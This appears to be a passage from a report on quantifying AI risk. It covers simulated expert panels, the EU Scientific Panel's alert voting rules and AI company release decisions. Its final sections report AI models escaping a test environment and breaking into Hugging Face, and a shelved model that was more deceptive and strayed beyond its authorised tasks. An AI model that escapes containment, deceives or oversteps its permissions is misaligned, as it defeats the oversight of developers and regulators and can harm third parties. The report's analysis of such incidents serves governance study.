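A small invented example shows how the estimates combine. It merges attackers and attempts into one factor and gives each factor three equally likely values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The middle values multiply to $40 million a year, the low ones to $5 million and the high ones to $320 million. The high value of each factor is four times the low one, but the highest total is 64 times the lowest. If the factors are independent, each extreme is only one of 27 equally likely combinations, and 19 of the 27 give between $20 million and $80 million. The mean is about $64 million, well above $40 million, because the high combinations are further above $40 million than the low ones are below it.

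With more factors and continuous ranges, listing every combination is impossible. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value for each factor from the expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damage.

Independence is a strong assumption. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that the models leave this out. In the example, if all three factors were always low, middle or high together, the mean would rise from $64 million to $122 million while the median stayed at $40 million.

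On each draw, the simulation picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's ranges, which produces an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' distributions for total damage. Averaging each factor across experts before multiplying would give a different total. If one expert chose all the low values in the table and another all the high ones, their totals would average $162.5 million, but multiplying their average factors would give only $78 million.

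Keeping each expert's answers together preserves a consistent view of the attack, but it lets the highest estimates dominate the mean, as in the earthquake studies. Similarly, the mean of the specialists' results is higher than at least three quarters of the simulation's results.

### Nine specialists and five personas

Repeating the exercise for nine models of similar size would take about 450 estimates per expert per round. The team therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as five personas, which were invented security experts with different backgrounds. The team used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates.

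On the extortion model, which both panels judged, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. The specialists also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. Unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, estimates of quantities such as the number of new criminals AI will attract have no upper limit.

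Nobody knows which panel was more accurate, but some of the simulated panel's answers can't be right, because they implied less risk from a system that could solve a harder task, even though that system could also solve all the easier ones. The specialists' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. Staying consistent may have been easier for the specialists because they saw all five tasks at once.

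For two of the nine kinds of attack, the simulated estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 had reduced the expected damage. The model's output included the argument that unreliable tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, but part of the reduction came from the width of its ranges. For quantities, the team calculated the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b as (a + 4m + b)/6. If the baseline values are 1, 10 and 100, the mean is 23.5. If the simulated panel keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10, and expected damage falls by more than half.

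Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated estimates of AI's effect, and one specialist checked those estimates for implausible values.

### Testing simulated panels on known answers

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study.) Their full method uses five personas and a language-model mediator that summarises the arguments between rounds. To test the personas on questions with known answers, they hid one AI system's benchmark score and had the five personas predict it in a single round from the other systems' scores. The table compares the personas' average prediction with a baseline guess, which is the average of the other systems' scores.

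| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation with true scores | GPT-5.1: average error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation | Claude Opus 4.1: average error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 points | 0.95 | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 points | 0.98 | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 points | 0.93 | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

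Memorization is unlikely to explain the two models' results on BountyBench and CyberGym, since both benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. An early version of Cybench came out before then.

The correlations depend heavily on knowing the systems' identities. When the names of the systems and benchmarks were withheld, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative correlations are expected here because hiding a strong system's score lowers the average of the rest. On BountyBench, part of the high correlation comes from recognising that some types of task are harder than others. Within a single type, the correlation was 0.71.

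The test therefore shows that language models can judge how capable an AI system is from its name, a description and its rivals' scores, but predicting how many criminals will use that system is a different skill. Seed questions for human experts raise the same doubt about whether skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones, though glaciologists' seed questions were at least about ice, the subject they were asked to judge.

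The personas' plausible ranges did worse than their averages, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading those ranges as calibrated. A risk model needs accurate ranges as well as accurate best guesses, because the ranges affect the mean.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot for the cyber models and linked Cybench to a single factor. The estimates of its two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by only 5.0 points, and therefore from the second panel's by at least 11.6. Its closeness to one panel is thus weak evidence that it was right.

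In the extortion study, the simulated panels again followed the specialists on probabilities but diverged on counts. They also gave much lower figures than the specialists for ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the personas started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the specialists' median at every capability level.

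One advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can find an ambiguous question and ask it again. But if they look for faults only where the models and people disagree, agreement will rise whether or not the people are right.

The third study was the 2019 ice-sheet exercise. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations published after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. Under high warming, where its medians were already below the human panel's, this would have reduced the agreement, though it may have made the estimates more accurate.

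Even perfect agreement would not prove that the estimates are accurate. Language models learn from what specialists have written, and for the ice sheets their training data may include the original study. If most specialists share a mistake, a model trained on their work will probably repeat it. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement as supporting evidence and say that none of their tests can provide final proof.

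### Five personas are not five experts

Copies of one model share its training and therefore most of its errors. In the first round of the extortion study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

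The personas' professions also made little difference. In the pilot study, replacing the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

If each persona is typically off by ten points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented but plausible figure), the average of five personas is typically off by 9.6 points and the average of fifty by 9.5. The average of five equally accurate experts with independent errors would typically be off by 4.5. Adding personas therefore narrows the spread of opinion without making the average much more accurate. Using models from several companies should help more, though these models often make the same mistakes.

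### What simulated panels are good for

Simulated panels have practical advantages even if they don't match the best experts. Few people understand both AI and cybersecurity, and a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, during which AI may change considerably. Researchers can run a simulated panel much faster and rerun it whenever an assumption changes.

One sensible use of simulated panels is to test a questionnaire before human experts see it. Organisers could try several wordings or option lists and see which ones change the answers. A panel of eleven people is too small to do this reliably. Such a test could have revealed the confusion over ransom payments. Simulated panels could also estimate the less important factors, so that specialists can spend their limited time on those that affect the result most.

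*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes several deeper problems that cheaper estimates don't solve. Methods developed for nuclear plants rely on engineers being able to list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI. Well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts, and the field has no agreed standard for a good model. Someone also has to check the models independently and keep them up to date. Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so people who build such models share these concerns.

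Researchers could test the cyber models by publishing the models' predictions before controlled experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Crime data could provide another test. One model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of extortion attacks per attacker will rise, and the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appeared, that would be evidence against the model, although better defences could also have prevented the rise.

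## The EU scientific panel on AI and company release decisions

Since June 2026, the European Union has had a Scientific Panel of AI experts with formal powers. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If enough members vote for it, the panel can also send the office a formal warning about a model, and the office must respond. The specialists who estimated AI risks for the Delphi study and the cyber models had no official role, and nobody had to act on their answers.

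### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission appoints up to 60 experts to the panel for renewable two-year terms under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Each of the 27 EU countries, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets one to three members, but the Commission can leave a country out if it has no qualified applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. At least four fifths of the members, or 48 on a full panel, must be nationals of these 30 countries.

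Members can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. The 2024 draft had a broader ban on "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). ICCL wanted any declared conflict to disqualify an applicant. The adopted rule is looser and doesn't mention contracts held by a member's employer, which matters for people whose organisations test models for the companies that build them.

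The national quotas caused more argument. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that member states had forced them on the Commission. Zenner doubted that every small country had someone ready to judge the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to choose people who had tested such models from outside the companies. ACM, a professional society for computing, objected instead to the upper limit in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), because scarce expertise may be concentrated in a few places. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported both the lower and upper limits in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), arguing that they would prevent a few countries from dominating while leaving about half the seats open.

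The membership suggests that the upper limit had more effect than the lower one. The European Commission's list has 49 members from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 are from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI. Seven countries have the maximum of three members. Every EU country has at least one, but Liechtenstein has none. The list doesn't name the candidates who missed out, so nobody outside the Commission can tell how much expertise the panel lost because of the quotas.

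Nationality is also a poor guide to whether experts will make different mistakes. The University of Cambridge reports that five panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one of its research centres. They come from five countries (Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland), so they look diverse under the quotas, but they have probably read and discussed much of the same work.

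### What it takes to raise an alert

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the company for changes or close the alert. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks start.

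An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, not of the votes cast. With 60 members that means 31 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. According to the Future of Life Institute, the draft had required a larger, "qualified" majority. The institute considered this too strict for an alert that does not force anyone to restrict a model, and the Commission lowered the requirement.

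A request to get information from a company needs the support of only a third of the members, or 20 of 60. The request has to come from a rapporteur, a member chosen to lead a particular task, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the company hands over documents, only the rapporteur and the task's other contributors, normally two, can see them. An alert based on those documents would need at least 28 votes from people who hadn't read them.

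The regulation leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which must cover voting "including through silence procedure". In a typical silence procedure, the organisers circulate a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless someone objects. Silence then counts as a yes, whereas in a vote on an alert it has the effect of a no. Suppose 25 members support a proposal, five oppose it and 30 don't reply. The proposal fails if it needs 31 explicit votes. If silence counts as consent, it has 55 supporters, but any of the five opponents can still block it if a single objection is enough.

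It is unclear which of these applies, and to which decisions. The Commission has to publish the rules of procedure, but its page on the panel didn't mention any when last updated on 5 November 2026, though the panel may still have some. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents companies and civil society among others, adopted its own rules on 16 November. The regulation doesn't specify whether panel members vote at the same time, and its list of documents to be published doesn't include vote counts or dissenting opinions.

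### How often 31 of 60 would get it right

Suppose each member judges correctly 60% of the time whether an alert is warranted, independently of the others. If all 60 vote, the panel raises an alert 93% of the time when one is warranted and 4% of the time when one is not. Abstentions quickly lower both rates, because an alert still needs 31 votes in favour.

| Members abstaining | Warranted alert raised, members 60% accurate | False alert raised, members 60% accurate | Warranted alert raised, members 70% accurate | False alert raised, members 70% accurate |
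|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 4% | 99.9% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.1% | 92% | below 0.01% |
| 15 | 14% | below 0.01% | 63% | below 0.01% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 15 members abstain and each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of the votes cast (23 of 45) would raise an alert 91% of the time when one is warranted and 9% of the time when one is not. Requiring two-thirds of all members, one possible version of the draft's higher threshold, would have cut the chance of raising a warranted alert to 18%, even if everyone voted.

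Abstentions are likely because the panel covers so many kinds of risk. In November 2026 its members discussed cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If an alert concerned a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, many members would have little basis for judging it. If half the panel abstained for that reason, the alert would fail, however strongly the biologists supported it. To prevent that, members without the expertise would have to trust the biologists and vote with them.

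That would solve abstentions by making the votes less independent. If 60 panel members relied on a rapporteur's summary that was sound only three times in four, like the trial report in the earlier example, they would still average 60% accuracy, but the panel would raise an alert in only 75% of the cases that warranted one and in 25% of the cases that didn't. Requiring more votes wouldn't fix this, because a misled panel could produce as large a majority as a well-informed one. A second person's independent summary of the same evidence would help more.

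The rule can also reject strong evidence and accept weak evidence. Under the assumption of independence, if members are right with probability a, then y votes for an alert and n against multiply the odds that it is warranted by

(a / (1 − a))^(y − n)

If each panel member is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a 31–29 vote multiplies the odds that an alert is warranted by 1.5², or 2.25. A vote of 28–5 with 27 abstentions multiplies them by 1.5²³, or about 11,000. Shared errors would shrink the second figure enormously, but the 28–5 vote would almost certainly remain the stronger evidence, even though only the 31–29 vote would produce an alert.

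Counting all members does stop a handful of people from issuing an alert in the panel's name when turnout is low. A better way to prevent that would be to require both a majority of votes cast and a minimum number of supporters, say 20. The 28–5 vote would then pass, but a 6–2 vote would not.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on how likely the alert was to be warranted before anyone voted. An alert is worth raising if, after the vote, the odds that it is warranted exceed the harm of a false alert divided by the harm of missing a real danger. If missing a real danger is 100 times as harmful as a false alert, the odds need only exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

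The table applies this rule to 60 independent members who all vote and are each right 60% of the time.

| Probability before the vote that an alert is warranted | Votes needed if the two mistakes cost the same | Votes needed if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 25 |
| 5% | 34 | 28 |
| 1% | 36 | 30 |

A simple majority is exactly the right threshold in the first row with equal costs, but there is no general reason to use it in other cases. At a starting probability of 5%, with a miss 100 times as costly, 28 votes are enough for a warning even though 32 members disagree. The vote lowers the probability to about 1%, which is still just high enough to justify a warning. Greater accuracy moves the thresholds back towards half. With equal costs and a 5% starting probability, the threshold falls from 34 votes to 32 if members are right 70% of the time.

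A missed alert is probably less harmful, relative to a false one, than the possible damage from a dangerous model would suggest. The AI Office can act without an alert and can ignore one, so a missed alert does only the harm that the alert would have prevented. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. A few false alerts would use up their time and could make them slower to believe the next one. Weighing these harms requires value judgements as well as estimates, and the Commission made both for the panel when it fixed the threshold.

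By this reasoning, the lower threshold for information requests makes sense because an unnecessary request does much less harm than a false public accusation. But the threshold is very permissive if everyone votes. If each member is right 60% of the time, the panel would authorise an unnecessary request 88% of the time, and the AI Office would have to filter these requests out. The threshold works better when few members have a view. Twenty votes in favour are strong evidence that the information is needed if nobody votes against, but if 40 members vote against, the result is evidence that it isn't needed.

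### Why unanimity can backfire

Requiring more votes can fail to protect companies from false alerts when members think about what their vote will achieve. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for a jury that must be unanimous to convict, and the same logic applies to an alert.

If a panel of eleven can raise an alert only by unanimous vote, a member's vote matters only when the other ten have all voted yes. A member who privately doubts the danger can therefore reason that, whenever their vote matters, ten colleagues have seen something worrying, so it is safer to vote yes. But if everyone reasons this way, a yes vote is only weak evidence of what the member saw.

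Suppose each member's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, an alert is as likely to be warranted as not, and a false alert is as bad as a missed one. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by voting differently, members with worrying evidence always vote yes, and those with reassuring evidence still vote yes about 81% of the time.

| Rule for a panel of eleven | Warranted alert raised | False alert raised |
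|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 92% | 8% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes on their own evidence | 2% | almost never |
| Unanimity, members reason about when their vote matters | 52% | 21% |

Unanimity with strategic members misses more real dangers than a simple majority does and raises more false alerts. A bigger panel doesn't make unanimity more accurate. With 60 members, the figures in the last row become 53% and 22%, while a simple majority makes almost no errors.

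The model leaves out the discussion that real committees can have before voting. Members who share their evidence honestly don't need to infer it by imagining how the others voted, though someone who cares more about one kind of mistake may not share everything. In a laboratory experiment, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that many people did vote against their own evidence when the decision had to be unanimous, although the theory fitted individual votes better than group decisions.

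The EU panel's majority rule for alerts avoids the worst of this problem. A silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects, would bring the problem back for any decisions it covered. A member with doubts might stay quiet because 59 silent colleagues seem satisfied, when many of them have similar doubts or haven't read the proposal.

### The panel's first six months

The European Commission announced the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The following month, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 autonomous agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic reported similar incidents during tests.

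On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that helps improve itself. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside testing and monitoring, following the panel's advice. The office sent more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

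The panel had helped write those questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies were asked to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether each breach had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, mainly to plan its work. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no alert.

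So far, the panel's known influence has come from suggesting questions to the AI Office, which was already investigating. The Commission hasn't described any vote on these questions, and the regulation doesn't require one for such advice. An alert would matter more if the panel saw a danger that the office was reluctant to pursue, because the office would have to decide within two weeks.

The extent of the office's power over models still in testing is disputed. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Companies may challenge that interpretation in court. Even if the Commission is right, the company still first decides whether to release a model.

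### Who decides inside the companies

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint a Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

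The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, along with feedback from staff and any outside experts. A written objection could therefore reach people with the power to question the decision, though the public might not see it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

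Neither document sets a voting threshold for the advisers. This avoids the faults of the 31-vote rule, since a chief executive can follow one specialist with a good argument over ten colleagues without one. But a chief executive under commercial pressure can also ignore that specialist, and outsiders can't calculate how often such a process would miss a danger.

Outside evaluators supply evidence to this process but have no vote or veto. They can test a model and publish their findings, within the access and confidentiality terms the company sets. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models, which makes it harder to leave evaluators out. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help it recognise signs that models are evading human control. The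 Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate models. Evaluators who work for the regulator depend less on the company's goodwill and can send their results to someone with the power to act on them.

### Two release decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

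Refusing to release a model is less drastic when the company can try again, as OpenAI did when it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the tests had exaggerated the problem, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of sales and given its competitors an opening. If it had released a model that really was deceptive, it might not have been able to undo the damage. This difference favours a low threshold for delay, provided that the company fixes the fault before the next release and doesn't just train the model to pass the tests.

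In April Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but less clear evidence of a practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, adding safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

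A yes/no vote on release would have had no place for limited access. Suppose eleven advisers rank three options as follows.

| Number of advisers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | General release | Limited access | No release |
| 4 | No release | Limited access | General release |
| 2 | Limited access | No release | General release |

If the advisers can vote only for or against general release, they reject it by six to five. If limited access is also an option, it beats general release by six to five and no release by seven to four in pairwise votes. This makes it the Condorcet winner, but it would come last if the advisers voted only for their first choices, because only two of them put it first.

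Unlike either extreme, limited access also lets selected organisations learn what the model does to real software before criminals have it. But someone could still steal the model or misuse an authorised account, and the company chooses who gets access first.

Public accounts of the two decisions explain the companies' main reasons but not how they combined the advice they received. The accounts omit which options the advisers considered, how many disagreed, and whether the chief executive followed the majority. OpenAI's decision could have come from a test score below a fixed limit, a unanimous recommendation, or one executive overruling a divided group. Each would justify a different degree of confidence in the next release. The companies could publish the options, the tally, and a summary of the objections without naming anyone or revealing how to misuse a model.
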